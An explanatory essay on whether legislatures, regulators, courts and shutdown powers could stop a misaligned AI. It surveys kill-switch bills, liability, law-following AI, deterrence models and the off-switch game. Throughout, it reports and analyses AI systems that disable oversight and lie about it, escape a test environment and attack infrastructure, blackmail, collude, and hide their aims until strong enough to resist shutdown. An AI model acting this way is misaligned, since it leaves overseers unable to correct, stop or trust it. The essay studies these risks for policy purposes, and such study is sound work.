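# Would Human Institutions Stop a Misaligned AI? Governments, Law and Shutdown Powers as a Check

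## How a policymaker's objection could reach a running AI system

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers, its users or the wider society did not intend and would reject. Researchers disagree about how likely such systems are to do serious damage, partly because they disagree about how people in authority would respond. Some expect legislatures, regulators, courts, ministers and armed forces to notice the problem, object and stop it. Others expect the objection to come too late or to change nothing. Who is right depends on the steps by which a public official's objection could reach the computers running the system.

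### What officials would be trying to stop

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that over 100 experts helped to prepare, defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. This definition is about behaviour, so a misaligned system need not be malicious or conscious. Ordinary training mistakes can cause misalignment. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that an answer was correct without making the answers more correct. An official reading a reassuring safety report is in roughly the same position as those evaluators.

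The core of an AI system is a model, which stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. With a hosted model, the developer or a cloud provider controls the computers, and customers send requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. A regulator can contact the company behind a hosted model, but nobody has a list of who owns the machines that hold copies of an open-weight model.

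Many AI systems now do more than answer questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans, work through multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or using websites, with little or no human oversight. In *The Law of Stop*, a law professor's study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, Perez (2026) distinguishes two parts of an agent that are easily confused. One is the model, which only produces output, and the other is a conventional program that acts on that output. If someone asks the agent to send an email, the model produces a request, and the program, which holds the email account, sends the message. People can therefore halt an agent by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, even if the model keeps producing output.

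### Objections an AI heeds and objections people enforce

A policymaker's objection can change what a running AI system does only if the developer has built the system to treat human objection as a reason to stop, or if people with power over the company, the cloud service or the chips force it to stop regardless of its goals. Otherwise, the system would keep processing requests even if a parliament voted unanimously to condemn it.

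Research on AI that accepts shutdown, including work on a formal model called the off-switch game, aims to make AI systems heed objections. A policymaker would most want this from a misaligned system, but that is where it is least dependable, because the training that went wrong may also have failed to make the system willing to accept objections. Telling the system to allow shutdown may not help much either. Perez concludes from a series of laboratory experiments that such an instruction is only one of the factors that affect the model's behaviour.

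Whether an objection works also depends on who makes it. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges on the orders of a stranger, who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. Even a system that worked as designed would presumably defer to whoever operates it, usually a company's staff, so a regulator with no power over the company would still be unable to intervene.

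An enforced objection needs no cooperation from the system, but it needs a good deal from people. One proposal sets out the whole path in unusual detail: the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House in July 2026. As Anadolu Agency described the bill at the time, it would not create a button in a government building. It would work through the company:

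1. The company would report a dangerous incident, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, within 15 days of becoming aware of it.
2. The Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, determine that an incident of the kind the bill covers had occurred, and issue an order proportionate to the danger.
3. The company would carry out the order on its own servers. Depending on the order, it might refuse new requests, cut off users, reduce the system's computing power, disable one capability or shut the model down.
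4. The company would confirm that it had done so, and officials could check through audits, operational data or inspections.

The department would never have direct access to the developer's servers. The bill is not law; Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Governments can also reach a company by other means. In June 2026, a US export-control order led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users, but officials still relied on the company to act on its servers.

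Perez identifies six places where someone could halt a running agent. The model's provider can stop it from generating output, or take down the servers on which it runs. The deployer, the business using the agent, can cut the agent's access to tools. Either the deployer or a cloud operator can shut down the server that runs the agent's program. A chip maker or regulator might withhold the processors, and a utility or data centre can cut the power. No single party controls all six, and a halt at one may leave the activity running at another, so an official may have to send the same order to several firms. For an open-weight model, the order would have to go to everyone running a copy.

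### The four links

Under any bill, enforcement depends on four conditions. Officials must know that the system is doing something they would reject, have the legal power to order a stop, and use that power. The stop must then take effect.

These requirements are separate, and any one of them can fail while the rest hold. Perez gives an example from outside AI. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and he died ten days later. The danger was in plain view, anyone present was entitled to press the marked stop button, and the escalator did stop once a transit employee intervened, but no one used the power to stop it in time.

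Perez had two language models from rival laboratories independently code about 1,400 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, what was missing varied with the kind of harm. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, it was mostly clear legal authority to use the practical means of intervening that existed. For physical harms and agentic systems, it was mostly the technical capacity to stop the system. The 80% figure is a poor estimate of how institutions would do against a dangerous system, because a catalogue of harms tends to omit cases where a system was stopped before it caused any. But the variation between kinds of harm suggests that solving the problem of legal authority would not solve that of technical capacity, or vice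 versa.

### What the links multiply to

Suppose each link has an 80% chance of holding if the ones before it have held. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so a government that would probably manage each step would still fail more often than it succeeded. At 95% per link, the chance that all four hold is about 81%, and the government would still fail nearly one time in five. To stop 99% of dangerous systems, it would need each link to hold about 99.75% of the time.

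A single weak link accounts for most of the chance that the chain fails. If three links each have a 95% chance of holding and the fourth has a 30% chance, the chance that all four hold is about 26%, and making the three strong links certain would raise it only to 30%. These probabilities are illustrative. Nobody has measured the real ones, and they would surely differ between a small national regulator dealing with a foreign developer and the US government dealing with a firm in California.

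So far the calculation assumes a single institution, but different governments, regulators and courts, as well as the company's own board, might each be able to force a stop. Suppose three institutions each have a 41% chance of success, any one success is enough, and their failures are independent. All three fail about 21% of the time (0.59 × 0.59 × 0.59), so at least one succeeds about 79% of the time. With ten such institutions, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. This is a serious reason for optimism, because institutions that are individually unreliable can together protect a society well, provided that they fail for different reasons.

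### When the institutions fail together

That proviso greatly affects the result. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, work through the same problem for technical safety methods, and the same mathematics applies to institutions. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together once in ten cases, and the nine extra safeguards add no protection. Likewise, if three institutions at 41% each are perfectly correlated, the combined figure is still 41%.

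Some correlation between institutions' failures would exist with any technology, because three regulators may all rely on the same company's incident report and need the same engineers to carry out an order. Unlike a flood or a chemical leak, an AI system may also act to avoid being stopped. Bengio and colleagues list the capabilities that researchers think a system would need to escape human control. Deception and the evasion of monitoring affect whether officials know about a problem. Persuasion could affect whether legislators grant a power and whether the people who hold it use it. A system able to copy itself to new computers could survive a stop that worked perfectly on the original. A system with all of these capabilities would weaken all four links at every institution at once.

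In a second invented example, there is an even chance that the system resists. If it does not, each link holds 95% of the time; if it does, each holds 50% of the time. Averaged over the two cases, a single institution succeeds about 44% of the time. Treating three such institutions as independent gives an 82% chance that at least one succeeds, but the correct figure is about 58%. Even that average is misleading, because the extra institutions help least when the system resists, which is the case people worry about. At least one of the three succeeds more than 99% of the time against the passive system, but less than 18% of the time against the one that resists.

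The evidence on how far present systems could do any of this has been changing. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable a loss of control, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Their examples came largely from laboratories. Models that researchers had told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements about it. Perez reports that by July, agents OpenAI was testing had broken out of their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face's own defences stopped the intrusion before the firm knew where it came from. The incident is some evidence that agents can get past controls meant to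 hold them, and also that an outside institution can stop them without special legal power.

### Where the four views part

People who think existing institutions would stop a misaligned AI trust all four links in the chain, especially the first and last. They expect monitoring to reveal dangerous behaviour in time, and they doubt that any system will become capable enough to defeat a determined effort to stop it. People who think a capable misaligned AI would win mainly doubt that a stop would take effect. They also doubt that officials would know in time, since a system able to hide its aims could wait until it was hard to stop. Others expect institutions to lose control gradually, a process close to what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control. They doubt that officials would use their power, because by then too much of government and the economy might depend on the systems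 for anyone to want them off. A fourth group, which includes Perez, thinks institutions can stop a misaligned AI only if people build the means to do so first. This group doubts that today's legal powers and technical controls are adequate, but thinks legislators and engineers can fix both.

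## The case that existing institutions would hold

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued this view most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet. They think it may transform economies, but that people will adopt it over decades and can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They offer this as the median outcome, and they expect plenty of harm, from job losses to mass surveillance. But they doubt that an AI system with the wrong goal could get past all the owners, regulators, auditors and security staff who could stop it from causing a catastrophe.

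Two other writers support parts of this case. The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, that people need a law that all sides find worth keeping, and that they don't need intelligent machines to share their values any more than they need other people to. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, compared AI systems with corporations in her 2022 *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case*.

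### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. They think the two are confused in a common argument for AI catastrophe, that humans control the planet because they are cleverer than other animals, so a machine cleverer than humans would end up controlling them. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools. An AI system should therefore be compared with people who have AI systems working for them, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it to be meaningfully more capable than those people.

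Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. They think greater capability may give a system more power, and enough power may put it beyond control. Researchers who worry about superintelligence tend to think nobody can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to give powerful systems good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining power. Their tools come mostly from ordinary engineering: permissions limited to what a task needs, circuit breakers that halt an operation at a preset limit, and designs that let people reverse what a system has done.

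A misaligned AI would be easier to stop because somebody owns almost everything a capable system would need. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that an AI cannot run without computing power. They compare a copy of a model's weights in an online folder to DNA in a test tube. The weights do nothing until someone runs them on computers, which cost money.

This argument is a good answer to the idea that intelligence alone confers control. It is weaker against a system that breaks into computers it doesn't own, and it fails if people give the system what it needs, either because it persuades them or because it is useful. Narayanan and Kapoor make a testable prediction that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They discount experiments in which subjects had little to lose, such as a £20 bonus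 they could give to charity, because people often donate to charity anyway. The prediction matters because a system that could reliably talk engineers into giving it passwords could gain control without owning the computers it uses.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be slow to hand over control to AI because it is useful when mistakes could do serious harm. In earlier work they compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, for purposes such as criminal sentencing, insurance and child protection, and found that most still relied on simple statistical models that were decades old. More complex tools are harder to test. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed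 antibiotics for sepsis, which a hospital cannot know in advance.

Regulators also slow the adoption of AI. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules introduced circuit breakers for the markets. Even where nothing dangerous is involved, people can use AI less than adoption figures suggest. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

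Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a misaligned AI system would have to earn access to important decisions. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might run red lights or steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with a factory. They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that the risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is.

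A system that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass all these early trials. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this possibility, known as deceptive alignment, and acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They treat it as an engineering problem that developers can work on by examining a model's internals, using other AI systems to look for deception, and placing defences around the model that do not depend on its honesty. Whether these measures are enough depends on whether detection improves faster than concealment. History offers little help with that question because earlier technologies, such as steam engines and sepsis software, did not try to deceive inspectors.

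The argument has another gap, because slow adoption limits what customers entrust to an AI system but offers little protection against a system that causes harm before anyone adopts it. OpenAI was still testing the agents that compromised Hugging Face, so no customer had yet entrusted them with anything. Kapoor and Narayanan have since conceded a similar point about human attackers, who can do damage without going through slow organisational adoption. The same must hold for an escaped agent. Still, the defences that stopped OpenAI's agents are the kind that Kapoor and Narayanan's essay recommends.

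### The corporation comparison

Grace points out that societies already live with powerful agents whose goals differ from their own. A large corporation can do things that no individual could. It pursues profit, which is not the same as human welfare, and it benefits from more money and influence whatever it sells. If superhuman capability and imperfect goals were enough to cause a catastrophe, Grace reasons, corporations should already have caused one. Most people do not believe they have, so the standard argument for AI catastrophe must be missing a premise.

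Her reasoning shows a weakness in the argument for catastrophe, but it doesn't prove that AI is safe. Someone who believes in the danger can supply the missing premise by claiming that AI systems will be far more capable than corporations, or will have goals much further from human ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor add evidence of how regulation has restrained corporations. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, because the harm fell on passengers, workers and customers. Regulation made the companies bear the consequences, which ended the race to the bottom. The same thing happened more quickly with self-driving cars. Cruise deployed aggressively, had a worse safety record than the more cautious Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Regulators did fairly little in these cases beyond setting standards and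 gathering evidence, but everyone knew they could revoke a licence.

The authors also give social media as an example that went badly. Companies competed to build more compelling recommendation systems, researchers could not agree on what harm the systems caused, and regulators were slow to act. By contrast, when a car hits someone, it is usually clear which company made the car. A misaligned AI could resemble either case. An agent that drained a bank account would be easy to notice, while one that slightly biased thousands of reports might go unnoticed for years.

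Corporations also differ from AI systems in a way that favours the pessimists. Corporations consist of people. Employees can refuse an order, leak a memo or testify in court, and a judge can send an executive to prison. All of this happens at human speed. An AI system has no staff who might have second thoughts, and it can copy itself. The comparison with corporations is strongest for the near future, when AI systems mostly work inside companies full of people, and it weakens as those people leave.

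### What governments would have to do

Governments still need to be vigilant on this view. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI's economic effects look normal so far but its dangers do not. They describe three features that make an intervention extraordinary: it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the usual democratic process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

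By that standard, a stop order could be quite ordinary. It would have none of the three features if a legislature had created the power to issue it and the order went to a company whose agent had already caused serious damage. An emergency decree that kept a new model off the market because it might be dangerous could have all three.

Kapoor and Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience, making the rest of society harder to damage. Against cyberattacks, they recommend using AI to test the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids, and paying security experts who report flaws. Against biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures work whether the attacker is a criminal or a misaligned AI, even when nobody can find the system's owner. That matters because Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open-weight models are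 only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting the leading companies gains little time.

However, they say the US government is badly placed to do this. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they think vetoes and procedures accumulated over decades have made it bad at all three. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency and auditing. The case that existing institutions would stop a misaligned AI therefore depends on those institutions working better than two of its leading defenders say they do now.

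### Law that binds the people behind the system

The most familiar legal way to govern an AI is to hold a person or company responsible for what it does. If a company must pay for the damage its agent does, it has a reason to test the agent, limit its permissions and turn it off when it misbehaves. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor place the main responsibility for accidents on developers and deployers. This approach doesn't require a new theory of machine minds, because the law only has to influence people.

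Arbel and colleagues support this kind of liability but think it will leave much of the problem unsolved. The first difficulty they raise is finding who is responsible. They imagine a householder who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out some small open-source agents, and together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, the small agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the connection.

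Knowing who is responsible may not help much either. The person might be abroad, dead or too poor to pay, or might have taken every reasonable precaution and still been unable to foresee what the agent would do. The authors compare this to a murder by a Walmart employee. Making Walmart pay could improve how it hires and supervises people, but no legal system would leave the murderer alone, since the murderer was best placed to prevent the crime. They argue that an AI agent is often in the employee's position, because watching everything it does would cost more than the agent is worth.

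### Training AI to obey the law

Developers could also design AI systems to follow the law. *Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that the law should place duties directly on AI agents and that developers should design agents to refuse illegal orders, including orders from the people they work for. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) surveys the wider field. Besides training systems to comply with particular laws, it suggests adapting the methods judges use to interpret unclear rules and using legal ideas about trust and delegation in the systems' design.

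Under current law, an AI system is not a legal person and has no legal duties. Developers can still train a system to act as the law would require of a human. Such a system would refuse, for example, to tell a customer a lie that would be fraud if a salesperson told it. This would be useful to policymakers because a system that reliably followed the law would obey a court's order to stop even if its owner told it to continue. The authorities would no longer have to act through the company.

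The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which it uses to train its Claude models, gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight. Claude may object to an instruction and refuse to take part, but it should not resist shutdown or retraining, or use deception, sabotage or secret copying to avoid them. If the parties instructing Claude disagree about oversight, Anthropic's official decision-making processes settle the matter. Anthropic says this is because current laws and norms make the company responsible for the model. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its late 2025 version, forbids models from pursuing their own goals, such as self-preservation or evading shutdown. It also forbids illegal actions.

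Under both documents, models are meant to accept human control from the developer, the businesses that build on its models and the users, but regulators have no place in that hierarchy. Kolt and colleagues criticise such documents more broadly because private companies write them, often with little openness or public input. Law at least comes from institutions that the public can hold to account.

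Replacing company rules with law creates other problems. An agent built in California might serve a German customer from a data centre in Singapore, and someone has to decide whose law it should follow. If two governments gave it opposite orders, a law-abiding system would have no obvious way to obey both. Much of criminal law also depends on the offender's intent, and it is unclear how that applies to a machine.

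More basically, training can fail to make a system obey the law, just as it can fail to make it accept shutdown. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations in which leading models used blackmail and deception when these served their assigned goals, even while acknowledging that they were breaking the rules. Kolt and colleagues themselves call legal alignment a "critical lower bound" and say it cannot replace the regulation of companies.

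### Making obedience pay

Hanson's preference for law over values suggests a way to govern a system whose training has failed. Locks and prisons can deter burglars who don't respect property. Similarly, if a system pursues any goal and can foresee the consequences of its actions, the law might make obedience the better way to achieve that goal.

A short calculation shows when this works. Suppose a system can gain G by breaking a rule. With probability p the authorities catch it, reverse the gain and impose a penalty F. Otherwise it keeps the gain. Breaking the rule is then worth (1 − p)G − pF on average, and obeying is worth nothing, so obedience pays when

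pF > (1 − p)G.

Suppose an AI system faces a penalty F of 100 if it is caught breaking a rule and makes a gain G of 20 if it is not. If the chance p of being caught is 0.3, the expected penalty is 30 and the expected gain is 14, so the system does better by complying. If p is 0.1, the expected penalty is 10 and the expected gain is 18, so it does better by breaking the rule. The tipping point is G/(F + G), or about 17%. If the system keeps its gain even when caught, complying is better only when pF > G, which raises the tipping point to 20%.

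Pierucci and colleagues build a framework for AI agents on the same principle. In their model, agents obey when the sanction for breaking a rule exceeds the most any of them could gain by breaking it. This requires monitoring to detect the violation, adjudication to confirm it, and enforcement to impose the penalty. They propose a public map of the states an agent can be in, such as active, warned, fined and suspended, with rules for moving between them. Software outside the agents reads their action logs and communications, moves offenders to more restricted states, and moves them back after good behaviour.

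The advantage is that nobody needs to know an agent's goals. An inspector checking a thousand agents for dangerous interactions would have to examine 499,500 pairs as well as each agent. The rules need checking only once, and the software then tracks all thousand agents. But this saving depends on the logs recording what the agents did. If an agent can hide a violation, the chance of detection, p, falls, and the authorities would need larger penalties to compensate. In the example above, a 10% chance of detection requires a penalty above 180, and a 1% chance requires one above 1,980.

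### Giving AI something to lose

An AI agent today has no money to pay a fine. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that giving AI systems rights to hold property, make contracts and sue would give those systems reasons to cooperate with people instead of fighting them. With Yonathan Arbel, they have since designed a legal form for this arrangement.

Arbel and colleagues call this form an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Identifiable humans would own it and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Every official action would carry a digital certificate, which the other party could check against a public registry in a fraction of a second. A managing AI could give its subordinates narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. If anything went wrong, investigators could trace the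 action to the A-corp and its owners, and a court could take its assets.

The authors expect AI managers to guard those assets carefully. Computing power is useful for nearly any goal, so a manager that handed control to an agent with different goals would risk losing the means to pursue its own. Badly run A-corps would waste their money and fail. Over time, the survivors would behave like single actors with stable goals, and fines would influence them much as they influence ordinary companies. A secret copy of a model that had escaped its A-corp would have no lawful money, and sellers of computing power would have good reason to prefer a registered customer.

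Arbel and colleagues see a legal precedent in Wyoming and Tennessee, which already recognise organisations that people govern through software. But they think registration would have to be mandatory for agents, and businesses would have to check it, because criminals and their suppliers often prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. These requirements would extend existing institutions a long way, which brings the proposal closer to the view that new means of control must come first.

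Arbel and colleagues recognise another weakness in this incentive. Humans own the A-corp and could take its profits. Unless the AI can use some of the assets for its own goals, confiscating them may do little to deter it. They suggest that owners might let a productive AI spend part of the money as it chose, as a kind of salary. Society would then be paying a possibly misaligned system to behave, and the system could spend that money on goals nobody has approved.

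### When a system can disable the enforcer

The main objection is that a penalty deters only while someone can impose it. If a system can corrupt the registry, take over the courts' computers or copy itself beyond anyone's reach, the expected penalty will be close to zero however large a penalty the legislature sets.

Deterrence can fail quickly when the numbers in the earlier example change. Obedience paid there because the system had a 0.3 chance of being caught, with a penalty of 100 and a gain of 20. If breaking the rule also gives the system more than about a 44% chance of disabling the enforcer before it can act, the system does better by breaking the rule. The gain is also likely to be much larger in such a case, because a system that defeats the enforcer can take whatever the enforcer was protecting. If the gain is 1,000, a 0.3 chance of a penalty of 100 would not deter the system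 even if the enforcer were perfectly secure.

Arbel and colleagues answer a version of this objection, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on people. Officials can watch and confiscate the resources a system gathers through an A-corp, whereas without A-corps it would look for less visible ways to gather them. The A-corp also gives the system a lawful income to lose. If that raised the penalty for being caught from 100 to 200, even a 10% chance of detection would deter the original offence, since the expected penalty of 20 would exceed the expected gain of 18. They concede that A-corps cannot solve the whole problem. The wealth that gives a system something to lose could also pay for its attempt to defeat the enforcer.

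They also reply that the enforcer would have allies. In an economy with many A-corps, most would profit from trade and order, so they would have reason to act together against one that broke the peace. Hanson had similarly argued that machines that rely on law to keep the peace among themselves would hesitate to break it against humans, because they would weaken their own protection. This works if the other systems have more to gain from the law than from joining one that breaks it. Pierucci and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, citing experiments in which AI agents in simulated markets colluded without being told to.

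Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the objection's assumption that a system could get into a position to disable the enforcer. It would need access to many separately defended organisations, each of which could notice something wrong. However, they leave military AI out of their analysis, and they concede that a single company whose agent controlled almost every consumer device could do catastrophic damage before market forces punished it. In both cases, people would have given the system its power in advance. Joe Carlsmith, who argues that a capable system would seek power because it is useful for many different goals, would add that such a system has good reason to wait for people to give it that power.

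## The case that a capable misaligned AI would not be stopped

People who hold this view expect officials to object, but think a capable system would foresee the objection and act before it could take effect. They argue that almost any goal gives a system a reason to prevent people from stopping it, and they predict that a capable enough system would succeed. Critics dispute both claims, and even people who accept the first disagree widely about the second.

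The worry that people might not be able to stop intelligent machines is about as old as the electronic computer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) quotes a 1951 radio address in which Alan Turing imagined people keeping such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing was less confident in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion programme at about the same time. He argued that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The article *Irony with a Point* reads the talk as partly ironic and aimed at intellectuals who feared for their jobs. Later writers tried to explain why turning off the power might stop working.

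### Why almost any goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

An AI system can resist shutdown without having a survival instinct. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep delivery costs as low as possible. The agent can't keep costs low after someone switches it off, so a plan that makes shutdown less likely will score better, other things equal, than one that doesn't. The same is true of an agent that proves theorems or sells insurance.

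The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this reasoning in *Superintelligence* (2014). He called self-preservation one of several convergent goals, meaning goals that help with many others. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists the others as keeping one's present goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the same argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book, they compare AI systems to drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel. On this account, the danger comes from indifference, since a system could harm people without wishing to.

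Simple AI systems have already learned to control resources that help them reach their goals. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to lock blocks in place to keep the seekers out. The seekers then learned to use a ramp to get in, and the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it in the room with them. The experiment shows that a system can learn to control useful objects without a direct reward for doing so. But the simulated world was very simple and the trainers did nothing to discourage this behaviour, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a system would behave after training that penalised it.

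Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any goal, so a highly intelligent system would not necessarily come to share people's objections. Carlsmith gives the example of a program designed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but would not lead it to conclude that it ought to win. He allows that intelligence and good goals might tend to go together in practice, but doubts that a system would adopt a goal just because it was right.

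### The off-switch game

Whether a system would let people switch it off depends on what it is trying to achieve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this with a small game between a human and a robot that has a plan. The robot can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or press the off switch.

Suppose the plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −20. The robot tries to do what is good for people, but only the human knows which value is correct. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot asks, the human allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, on average.

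Now suppose the robot has its own goal and is certain that the plan is worth 10 toward it. The human still judges the plan by its value to people and blocks it 40% of the time, so asking first is worth only 6 to the robot, compared with 10 for acting without asking.

| | Act without asking | Switch itself off | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that serves people and is unsure about the plan | −2 | 0 | 6 |
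| Robot certain that the plan is worth 10 to its own goal | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The first robot benefits from the human's refusal because it learns that its plan was bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot that serves the human, and thinks its plan could turn out good or bad, does best by asking, provided that the human chooses rationally. For the robot with its own goal, the human's refusal contains no useful information. It is like a random lightning strike that destroys the robot 40% of the time and lowers its payoff by 4 on average.

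Even a robot that serves people may do better to act without asking if the person overseeing it makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. In the example above, suppose the robot is 95% sure the plan is good and the human chooses wrongly a fixed share of the time. Acting is then worth 8.5, and asking is better only if the human errs less than about 10% of the time. If the robot is certain the plan is good, any chance of human error makes acting better. A court or legislature working from a company's summary might well be wrong more than 10% of the time, so a well-meaning but overconfident system could override it.

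*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, because the original assumptions about both are typically unrealistic. A useful aim for designers, based on the game, is to build systems that serve people and remain unsure what people want. The game is less reassuring about a system whose training has already gone wrong, since such a system may resemble the robot with its own goal.

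Researchers at MIRI have looked for ways to make even a flawed system accept correction, and they call such a system corrigible. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, another supplement to the book, dates the proposal to 2014. One approach adjusts the system's goal so that it loses nothing by being shut down. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this approach at best produced a robot that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

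### Why a system would cooperate while it was weak

The robot in the game can always bypass the human, but a real attempt might fail. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in shutdown. For the robot with its own goal, bypassing the human is worth 10s, while asking is still worth 6. It does better by asking whenever its chance of success is below 60%, so an observer would see a robot that submits every plan for approval. If new tools or wider access raised its chance to 70%, it would stop asking, even though its goal had not changed.

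Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that a system too weak to defy people has a reason to cooperate with them whether or not it shares their aims, so its good behaviour at that stage is poor evidence of what it will do later. Narayanan and Kapoor's paperclip robot therefore doesn't settle the matter, because a more capable robot would stop at red lights to avoid being shut down.

Concealment helps the system further. If hiding a plan's drawbacks raised the chance of approval from 60% to 90%, asking for approval would have an expected value of 9, and the robot would do better by openly defying people only if it had more than a 90% chance of success. A system in this position does best by winning people's trust, and has little reason to fight until it is almost sure to win.

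Carlsmith argues that a system with long-term goals has reason to pass people's tests and show how useful it can be, because it has more influence once deployed. A sophisticated system would understand what the testers were looking for even if it did not care about it. He expects weaker systems to misbehave openly, which should alert people, but these warnings may become rarer as systems get better at predicting which misbehaviour people will notice. People might then conclude that the early failures came from a lack of intelligence and that newer models are safe. Penalties for lying could make this worse by teaching a system to avoid only the lies its trainers can detect.

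However, Carlsmith is unsure how common such deception would be. The system must care about what happens after testing, expect to gain enough from deployment to justify the effort, and deceive people who are looking for deception without being caught. Waiting is also risky, because developers often retrain and replace models. A system that expects to lose its goals in the next round of training may do better to act early, when people still have a good chance of stopping it.

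### Whether it would succeed

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than people at almost every mental task, would defeat any attempt to stop it. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, a supplement to their book, they argue that companies are reluctant to turn off systems that earn them money and have found reasons to dismiss earlier warning signs. They expect a smarter system to hide its plans until it could escape. It might move to a rogue state's data centre or run smaller copies of itself on stolen computers. By the time its operators noticed, turning off the original would accomplish little.

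The argument about companies is weaker when a government intervenes, as one did when Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026. The argument about escape is harder to answer, because a system's need for computing power protects people only if the computers' owners notice or refuse to help.

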